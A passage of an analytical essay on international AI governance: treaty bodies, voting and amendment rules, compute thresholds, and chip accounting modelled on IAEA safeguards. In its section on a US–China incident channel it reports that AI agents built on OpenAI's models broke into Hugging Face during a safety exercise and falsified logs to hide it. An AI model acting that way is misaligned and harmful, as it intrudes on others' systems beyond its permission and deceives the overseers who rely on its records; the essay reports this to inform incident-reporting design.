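If the convention is in force and one party's police use an AI system that discriminates against a minority, the first check is domestic. Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and people whose rights are affected must be able to complain to national authorities.

If that fails, the matter could reach the Conference of the Parties, the assembly of all the states (and the EU) that have ratified the convention. The Conference has no inspectors, and the Council of Europe's existing secretariat assists it. It reads the parties' periodic reports, discusses problems and can recommend how to interpret the convention. According to the explanatory report, these recommendations are not binding, but parties should consider them in good faith. Another party could open a dispute, but the two sides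 would then have to settle it by negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on. The Conference can only advise them, and only if both consent.

It cannot send a team to the police force, demand the software from its supplier, or fine or suspend the offending state for the breach. Its one power that resembles a sanction is to restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles, or with which the Council has cut relations on similar grounds. Breaking the AI convention is not itself a reason to use this power, so a party could ignore every recommendation and keep its seat.

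This arrangement may be tolerable for human rights, since victims of breaches can often go to a court or a journalist. A treaty limiting AI training runs could not rely on complaints in the same way, because no victim of a secret run would know about it.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two forums by resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Its job is to write a yearly report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and informs policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others.

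In Geneva in July 2026, the panel released its first global assessment and the Dialogue held its first session. The Swiss minister responsible for the 2027 summit told the session that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The panel's role is much the same as that of the International AI Safety Report, but the panel has a mandate from the General Assembly. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has authority to test a model or to decide whether a state has broken a promise.

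Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argued that month that the UN works only on the "demand side" of AI. It publishes ethical principles and studies the effects on society, but has no technical staff where companies build frontier models and no arrangement for evaluating training runs. Britain and the United States test models under voluntary agreements with the main developers, and he asked why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He also described how the US government had used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then let about a hundred American institutions use it two weeks later, and how other governments had to accept both decisions.

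As a remedy, he proposes that the UN form a small evaluation unit from staff and facilities it already has, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite the developers to extend their existing agreements to the unit. He concedes that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories, but says the same was true of nuclear facilities in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work.

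The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because IAEA inspectors never had the job of checking the weapons programmes of the United States and the Soviet Union, which helped to create the agency. They mostly check countries that have promised not to build such weapons. AI inspectors, by contrast, would need to enter the countries with the most advanced programmes. A UN unit working by invitation would see only what developers chose to show it, but it could still be worth having, because it would train international staff and give smaller countries some information of their own.

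### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international body for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang presented the idea at a conference in Shanghai, which the government suggested as the headquarters. A year later, academics were still debating its structure. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, set out his own design, not the Chinese government's.

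Huang wants a treaty-based organisation that would set minimum safety standards, monitor compliance and help developing countries obtain technology. States would start with a framework convention and add protocols as they agreed on more. One protocol could create a facility for evaluating frontier models, and another could create a consortium for sharing computing power. Committees of specialists would draft the standards, and a council including developers and affected communities would give advice. Wealthier members would pay into a technology transfer fund.

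The fund and the shared computing power could attract many of the countries that came to the Paris and New Delhi summits for access and investment. They give the United States less reason to join, because it would be paying to spread a technology in which it wants to keep its lead. Like the Paris statement, Huang's design covers only civil AI, and it leaves military uses to separate treaties.

### Washington and Beijing

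The United States and China have started talking about AI directly. After a three-day summit in Washington, the governments of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced on 26 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

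The two governments use different names for the arrangement. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) in *The Express Tribune*, a Pakistani newspaper. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of adopting it. Trump wants the change because "artificial" sounds fake to him, so the two governments probably mean the same technology. But a duty to report incidents would need an agreed definition of the systems it covers, and "super intelligence" usually means something far more capable than the software that has caused incidents so far.

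Trump also limited what the talks could achieve. He said the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### What an incident channel would need

VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists how the channel might work. Their answers amount to a short list of requirements:

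- **A trigger.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested cases in which an autonomous agent breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- **Reporting at home.** Each government must first require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, or it will have little to pass on.
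- **A threshold and a route.** The two sides have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach the leaders quickly.
- **Staff.** Triolo thought that each side would probably need dedicated technical people, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution. He added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

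In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have had evidence of an intrusion for a week after the attack ended, while the US government would have had nothing to report because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were involved. The channel should therefore also let the country under attack ask whether the other side's systems are involved, and oblige the other side to check.

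Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, but a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Checking a notification would require access to logs or staff that neither government has offered.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

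Without a text, the scope of the understanding is uncertain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Bessent as first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a machine to choose targets once a person had approved the operation. Bessent also did not say what counts as involvement, so an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation could count. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the limits were clear. He added that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

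Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would continue regardless. Four days before his interview, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The September plan included a November round of the AI dialogue, but the Reuters and VOA reports published after Shenzhen describe only the leaders' understanding and no working incident channel.

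### Duties, organs and powers

Only the Council of Europe convention contains legally binding duties, and they have not yet taken effect. The UN has a panel that is already operating but imposes no duties. No body in the table below has the power to verify what a frontier developer is doing.

| Process | Binding duties | Organ | Power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | Conference of the Parties, once in force | None internationally; each party oversees itself |
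| UN scientific panel | None | Forty experts | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | A recurring meeting | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None from the proposal itself | Proposed in 2025; form still under debate in July 2026 | None yet; Huang's design includes monitoring |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None announced | Talks between officials; no joint staff announced | None |
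| Shenzhen understanding | None in writing | None | None |

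## Who decides in a treaty body and how its rules are updated

The assembly of a treaty body usually meets once a year, approves the budget and elects most or all of the council. The council supervises the secretariat and judges whether a member has broken the rules. The IAEA and the OPCW both work this way, although a government accused of cheating would need more allies to avoid a finding against it at the IAEA than at the OPCW.

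These organs must also keep technical rules up to date. The OPCW took 600 days to add a family of nerve agents to its lists, and started only after someone used one of them in an attack in an English city. A treaty that limited training compute would need updates far more often, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

### The IAEA and the OPCW compared

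| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | General Conference, one vote per member | Conference of the States Parties, one vote per member |
| Council | Board of Governors, 35 members | Executive Council, 41 members |
| Seats tied to technology | 13, for the most advanced nuclear states | 16, as a rule for the largest chemical industries in each region |
| Usual council majority | More than half of the votes cast | Two-thirds of all members |
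| Head of the secretariat | Appointed by the Board with the Conference's approval, for four years | Appointed by the Conference on the Council's recommendation, for four years, renewable once |
| Budget | The Board proposes, and the Conference approves it or sends it back | The Council submits, and the Conference adopts |
| Inspection on suspicion | The agency asks the state for access | Any party can request one, and the Council can stop it |

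Under the Statute of the IAEA, the outgoing Board picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. This fills 13 seats at present, and the General Conference elects the other 22, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues describe in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The 13 have nearly permanent seats but no veto. When all 35 members vote, 18 votes can decide most questions, including whether a state has broken its obligations, so the 22 elected members could in principle outvote the other 13.

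The OPCW's Council gives less weight to world rank and more to region. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides 40 of the 41 seats among five regions, and the last alternates between Asia and Latin America. Each region reserves some of its seats for its largest chemical producers, judged by published data. Decisions of substance need 28 votes, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against. Fourteen members can therefore block a finding, whereas blocking one at the IAEA takes half the votes cast.

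Either formula would cause arguments in an AI treaty, because governments could rank themselves by the chips they host, the models their companies build or the equipment they make. The Netherlands would rank low on the first two measures and very high on the third, because it is home to the main maker of advanced chipmaking machines. The OPCW's reliance on published data is probably safer, since it leaves incumbents less room to choose their own successors.

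A minority can also use the budget to constrain a treaty body. The IAEA's budget needs two-thirds of the votes in both the Board and the Conference, so a third of the members can block funding for an inspectorate that they could not abolish. The IAEA and the OPCW both charge their members roughly according to the UN's scale of contributions, and a member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. The IAEA has roughly 2,500 staff and the OPCW about 500, though much of the IAEA's work is on nuclear power, medicine and safety. The OPCW's budget for 2020 was about €71 million, according to the encyclopaedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

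Staff in both organisations may not take instructions from any government or other outsider. An AI inspectorate would rely heavily on this rule, because many of the people who can audit a training run have worked for the companies it would inspect.

### Who can send inspectors

Neither council votes on each routine inspection. When the IAEA's staff suspect something that routine visits would miss, they can ask the state for a special inspection under its safeguards agreement. If the state refuses, the Board can declare access essential and urgent.

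Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another party's territory. The Council can stop the inspection only with a three-quarters majority, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. That is 31 of 41 members, so the Council cannot stop an inspection if eleven members decline to vote against it.

The difference would matter in the earlier example, in which State B finished its secret training run while the council was still debating. Prolonged debate can delay an inspection if the council must vote to start it, but if the council must vote to stop it, the inspectors set out on time even while members are still debating. A body that expected to investigate 90-day training runs would have good reason to copy the OPCW's rule, though it would still need a separate vote after the inspection to find a breach.

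### Consensus, two-thirds and double majority

Consensus means that a decision passes if no state objects. No state can complain afterwards that it was overruled, but any single state can block a decision. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Critics accuse Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists.

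The OPCW's Conference tries for consensus first. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to look for a compromise, and then two-thirds of the votes cast are enough. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation power to name those responsible for chemical attacks. The vote produced a quick decision, but opposition continued. The next budget included money for this work, and the Conference could not adopt that budget by consensus, according to CBW Events, which follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy.

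A double majority requires support from two groups counted separately. The Montreal Protocol, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), lets the parties tighten certain limits by a two-thirds vote as a last resort when consensus fails. The votes in favour must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

Suppose an AI treaty has 100 parties, 10 of which host most of the world's AI compute, and all of them vote.

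| Rule | Votes needed | Fewest host states in favour | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | None may object | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 0 | 34 |
| Double majority | 67, including 6 of the 10 hosts and 46 of the 90 others | 6 | 5 hosts |

With a plain two-thirds rule, 67 states that own hardly any AI chips could order the closure of every large data centre. They would have a fair claim to legitimacy, since everyone lives with the risks. But if the ten hosts then left the treaty, the new rule would restrain almost nobody. The double majority prevents this by requiring six hosts. It is slower, because the supporters have to win two campaigns, and five hosts can stop a measure that the other 95 states want. (The requirement for 46 of the others does no work in this example, since 67 votes must include at least 57 of them anyway.)

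The double majority still gives each state one vote within its group, which could be a serious flaw for AI. Suppose State A hosts 45% of the compute, State B hosts 25%, and the other eight hosts share 30%. Six of the smaller hosts could help pass a rule that both A and B reject.

The Montreal Protocol's original rule would handle this case better. Until the London Amendment, set out in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An equivalent test for AI would require the supporters to host at least half of the compute. A and B could then block a rule together, but neither could do so alone. However, a state with more than half of all compute would have a veto, and the other 99 might see little reason to belong to the treaty.

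The IAEA's Statute needed eighteen ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Once it was in force, those five had no collective veto over ordinary decisions. An AI treaty could combine a similar entry condition with a double majority for later changes, but it would still need to specify what happens if A or B withdraws.

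### Amending a treaty and adjusting it

Changing a treaty's text normally requires the consent of national governments, and often of parliaments. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members, after which it binds every member. According to the 1989 edition of the *Statute*, members completed this process three times in the agency's first three decades. In 1999 the Conference approved another amendment, to enlarge the Board to 43 seats. The Board still had 35 when Wasil and colleagues described it in 2024, because too few governments had formally accepted the amendment.

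The amendment procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* is even harder to satisfy. More than half of all the parties must vote for an amendment, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. In a treaty with 100 parties, an amendment would fail if one party voted against it or if one of its 51 or more supporters never ratified it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can cut the permitted production and consumption of chemicals it already covers through adjustments, which are quicker than amendments. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the parties meet to decide on it. If adopted, it binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates the decision, under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's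 *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both routes, adjustment and amendment, at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride and set up a fund to help developing countries comply, took effect in August 1992 and only for the states that had ratified it. The parties adjusted the limits again in Copenhagen in November 1992, and those changes bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

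Governments that ratify the protocol consent once, in advance, to future limits they might vote against, but only to changes of a known kind. A state that joined in 1990 could not be sure how fast it would have to cut a listed chemical, but it knew that no adjustment could add a new chemical or a new type of duty.

An AI treaty could make a similar distinction. The parties might agree in advance that they can change the FLOP threshold for training runs by adjustment, but that extending the treaty to running models for customers would need an amendment. Lowering the threshold far enough would bring in universities and small companies that nobody had in mind when the treaty was signed, so the treaty could set a floor below which an adjustment could not take it.

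### How the OPCW changed its chemical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, largely determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Changing them does not require ratification. A state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation is accepted. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties. An uncontested change that used all the time allowed would take about a year.

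A single objection sends the matter to the next Conference, as happened the first time states used the procedure. On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury with a novichok, a nerve agent that was not on the CWC's schedules. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces what followed.

| Date | Step |
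|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of these agents |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own package of five additions |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the three-country proposal, with Russia dissociating itself |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes against the Russian package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
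| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the three-country proposal and a revised Russian one together |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect for every party |

The Conference settled the three-country proposal through a trade, though it could have held a two-thirds vote. Russia dropped its objection once the others had accepted its revised list, as Kimball reported in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The trade delayed the decision by months but avoided a repeat of the 2018 quarrel, and the change bound Russia along with everyone else.

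The longest delay came before the procedure began. Published accounts of a secret Soviet programme to develop novichoks had been available for years, and the OPCW's scientific advisers had mentioned them in 2012. Several states called for action in April 2018, but Kelle notes that they did not fully realise a state had to make a formal proposal, and none did so until October. An AI treaty could avoid that delay by letting the secretariat or an expert panel start the process.

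Even a promptly updated list would have had gaps. In August 2020, two months after the change, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on any schedule. OPCW analysis showed that the agent's structure combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted use and has an amount suited to that use. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The convention's schedules list chemicals to help inspectors decide where to look, but the ban also covers new chemicals that aren't listed. Kelle recommended that the parties reaffirm this principle, and I expect any AI treaty built around a numerical threshold to need an equivalent.

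### Scientific and technical panels

A treaty body needs someone to tell its diplomats when a rule is out of date. The Montreal Protocol uses three panels for this, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the technology and cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties endorsed the panels in 1989, according to UNEP, and the protocol requires an assessment at least every four years. The parties can also request extra studies in between. Diplomats can ignore the panels' reports but cannot rewrite them.

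The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. The Director-General appoints its members in consultation with the parties, and they serve as individuals. After the Salisbury attack, the Director-General asked the board about new nerve agents. The board advised the parties to consider changing the schedules, but had no power to propose the change itself.

The ozone panels are the better model for AI because their timetable does not depend on a crisis and their work is used directly in decisions on limits. But their four-year interval between assessments would be much too long for a compute limit. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has a yearly timetable but no treaty limits to advise on. A technical panel for an AI treaty would also need unpublished data from AI companies about how efficiently they train models. Because the companies would have a stake in the panel's findings,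 it should be able to check their figures with its own experiments.

### How a compute limit goes out of date

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without approval. A developer would need to run about 32,000 of the chips from the earlier example for 90 days to reach the limit. Better algorithms then reduce the compute needed for the same capability.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed for 90 days |
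|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 |
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9,900 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 900 |

Nobody knows the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Their data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they miss later gains from training models to reason through problems. A sixfold yearly gain is above their range but hard to rule out today.

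The procedures described above are slow by comparison. During a change that took 600 days, like the novichok one, efficiency would improve about 6-fold at the middle rate and 19-fold at the fast one. During a Montreal-style adjustment, with six months' notice and eight months to take effect, it would improve between about 4-fold and 8-fold.

The parties could instead write the reductions into the treaty from the start, as the London Amendment did for some ozone-depleting chemicals. It cut one group to 80% of its 1989 level from 1993, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000. A compute limit that fell by a factor of three each year would keep pace if the middle estimate were right. If the true gain were a factor of six each year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years.

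A falling limit also eventually becomes too low to enforce. If it fell by a factor of three a year, it would drop from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a little over six years, and 32 of the same chips could reach that in 90 days. No inspectorate could keep track of every group of 32 chips. Lowering the limit can keep a fixed level of capability under control for several years, perhaps fewer, but not indefinitely.

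There is a case for raising the limit instead. If the aim is to watch only the most advanced developers, a fixed limit will cover more and more ordinary projects as hardware gets cheaper. Defences may also improve, making a capability that was alarming one year manageable three years later. The parties would have to decide whether the limit should track a fixed level of danger or the most advanced developers, because the two aims can require changes in opposite directions.

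### Who should move it

The literature has not settled whether a treaty body should decide by consensus or majority vote, or how its mandate should be updated. *International AI Institutions* lists both as open questions. Wasil and colleagues recommend strong technical expertise in the governing bodies so that they can keep up with the technology, but expertise does not determine how much risk or cost a government should accept.

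The EU offers a working example on a smaller scale. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. But courts and a shared legislature restrain the Commission, and the United States and China would be unlikely to give an international secretariat the same freedom.

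In a more plausible arrangement, a technical panel would propose a figure every six months and the council would adopt it by double majority, within a range set by the treaty. Objections could go to the assembly, as at the OPCW, but the new figure should apply in the meantime. Otherwise one state could gain a year of unrestricted training just by objecting. However, a mistaken figure would also apply for a year, so host states would probably insist on a narrow range.

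### What else could trigger the rules

Compute is hard to replace as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an inspector can check it against chips and power use without seeing the model. A capability test can reveal danger more directly, but only after the model exists, when a thief could already copy its weights.

A compute limit on its own leaves several gaps. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers and recover much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. The developer can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which adds capability without adding to the training compute. And a specialised model for designing proteins might be dangerous at a scale that would be harmless for a chatbot.

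The treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention in combining a numerical threshold with a broader prohibition. It could prohibit developing specified dangerous capabilities, regardless of compute, and use the FLOP threshold to decide who must file declarations and admit inspectors. A test result, a serious incident or credible evidence from a whistleblower could bring a smaller project under the same scrutiny. EU law already allows a modest version of this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

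Broader triggers would give the treaty body more discretion, and governments would fight over how the body used it. Test results are also easier to dispute than a FLOP count. A sensible division would let the FLOP count trigger duties automatically but require a council vote before other evidence could trigger them. This would give small developers some protection from speculative demands, but the response to a dangerous model that nobody expected would be slower.

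## How parties declare what they have and how it is counted

Under an AI treaty, each party would probably have to declare its AI chips, the data centres that hold them and its large training runs. The closest working model is the IAEA's safeguards system for nuclear material. Chips would be easier to count than plutonium, because they come in whole units and few factories make them. But even a perfect count of declared chips would not reveal hidden chips or show what the declared ones were computing.

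### Balancing the account

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), a state sends its first full report within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect, and then reports every change. The state divides its facilities into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. The operator measures the whole stock, usually once a year.

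The account works much like a shop's stocktaking. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the book stock, the amount that should be there. Subtracting the measured closing stock leaves the "material unaccounted for". Here is an invented balance for a small reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 |
| Receipts | + 800 |
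| Shipments | − 750 |
| Book stock | 250 |
| Measured closing stock | 244 |
| Material unaccounted for | 6 |

The missing 6 kg might be in a bomb workshop or stuck in the pipes, or it might never have existed if an instrument read slightly high when the fuel arrived. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected standard error of about 1% for the material balance at a plant of this type, which is 8 kg on 800 kg of receipts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant from which nothing had been taken would show an apparent loss of 6 kg or more about 23% of the time. The agency therefore does not treat unaccounted-for material as proof of diversion, its term for moving material to a forbidden use.

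8 kg of plutonium is also the amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. If the agency set its alarm so that an honest plant triggered it only 5% of the time, the alarm would sound at an apparent loss of about 13 kg and would catch a theft of 8 kg only about one time in four. A theft would have to be about 26 kg, enough for three bombs, for the agency to have a 95% chance of catching it with the same rate of false alarms. At a plant ten times the size, the measurement error in kilograms would be roughly ten times as large.

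The problem mostly disappears when the material comes in countable pieces. Fuel for a power reactor arrives in numbered assemblies, so the records should match the physical stock exactly, and any difference needs to be explained.

Inspectors cannot stay at every plant all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and some electronic seals record the time of each opening. If the seal is intact, the inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. A broken seal may only mean that somebody was careless, so the agency measures the material to find out.

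### How much and how soon

For each nuclear material, the IAEA plans around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates the "conversion time", how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
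|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that detecting a diversion of nuclear material should take about as long as converting the material for use in a weapon, though detection may take longer in states where the agency has found no sign of hidden activity. An inspection plan therefore has goals for both quantity and timeliness. In practice the agency gives more weight to quantity, according to Heinonen (2017), a former head of its safeguards department.

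An AI treaty would probably have to reverse that emphasis. The equivalent of conversion time is the length of a training run, and a yearly stocktaking could easily miss an entire 90-day run.

### Iraq and the limits of a correct declaration

Safeguards specialists call a declaration correct if everything in it is true and accounted for, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Material accounting is good at testing correctness, but before 1991 the IAEA did little to test completeness.

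Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium and design a weapon. The equipment included huge magnet poles for separating uranium isotopes, pictured in the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Some of the secret work had taken place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other major parts of the programme were far from any declared site, so routine safeguards would probably never have found them, according to *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT).

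Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, explain how the system allowed this. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points within declared facilities. A state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build almost all of it without telling anyone. It also did not have to report imports of enrichment equipment, and Iraq bought a great deal of it. In the year before the war, other governments tracked and intercepted some of these purchases but did not give the IAEA the evidence, perhaps because it did not point to particular sites.

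The agency had authority to look beyond what states declared. Its agreements covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, and it could ask for a special inspection. But such requests had come to seem confrontational, and the director general needed a compelling case before making one. An AI treaty could easily repeat this mistake by giving its inspectorate a broad mandate but organising its daily work around the sites governments chose to declare.

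In 1992 the IAEA's Board began asking for design information much earlier, and states must now send preliminary details as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Larger changes needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it reports on activities from uranium mining to waste storage, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site and can take swabs and other samples elsewhere to look for traces of secret work.

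Negotiators kept some of the gaps to limit the cost to industry. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the protocol's equipment lists contain no dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and that states routinely report exports of listed equipment but not imports. A treaty on AI chips could not leave out dual-use items, because nearly every chip it covered would be dual-use.

The protocol is also voluntary. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in 2024, and 137 of those also had the protocol. The agency concluded for 75 of the 137 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Even the stronger conclusion means only that the agency looked widely and found no sign of anything hidden.

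The Chemical Weapons Convention uses two kinds of declaration. Parties must fully declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, but they declare ordinary industrial production only above set amounts. For example, a party must declare any factory that produces more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. Inspectors check that the factory's activities match the declaration, but they don't try to account for every kilogram. An AI treaty could combine the two approaches by counting every powerful chip but requiring details only for training runs above a threshold.

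### Which nuclear tools transfer

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. She sorted them by source of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news articles and tips from other governments. The agency compares all three, so a lie in one may conflict with evidence from another. For each tool, she looked for an equivalent in AI model development or in compute. She then judged whether each equivalent was technically possible, whether it needed international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start.

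She discusses three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, company announcements, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary extra reporting by states | Companies publish more about incidents, compute use and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

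The open-source database is the easiest to copy because it needs nobody's permission. The IAEA's version automatically collects articles, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries and correct the labels. Researchers could build one for AI with modest funding. It would be incomplete, but an inspectorate could use it to decide where to start asking questions.

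Krawec gives the hardware list a low rating mainly because no international authority exists to demand one. This suits her purpose, which is partly to find steps people could take within a year, but a treaty would create that authority. For a treaty body, the list would be the most important of the three, because news reports and voluntary disclosures cannot show how many chips a country has.

Many of the other tools are hard to apply to AI because they depend on measuring nuclear material. A swab from a wall can pick up particles that reveal what people handled in the room years earlier. Chips leave no such residue after a training run, so if the operator has wiped the logs and hidden the model, inspectors may see only an ordinary data centre.

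### A register of chips

A treaty could require the manufacturer to register each powerful AI chip as it leaves the factory, under a serial number that stays with the chip until it is destroyed. Owners would report every sale, move and failure. Inspectors would calculate how many chips a state should have in the same way as they do for plutonium. Suppose State B starts the year with 400,000 registered chips, receives 150,000, exports 20,000 and scraps 30,000. It should have 500,000. If inspectors find 488,000, then 12,000 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference.

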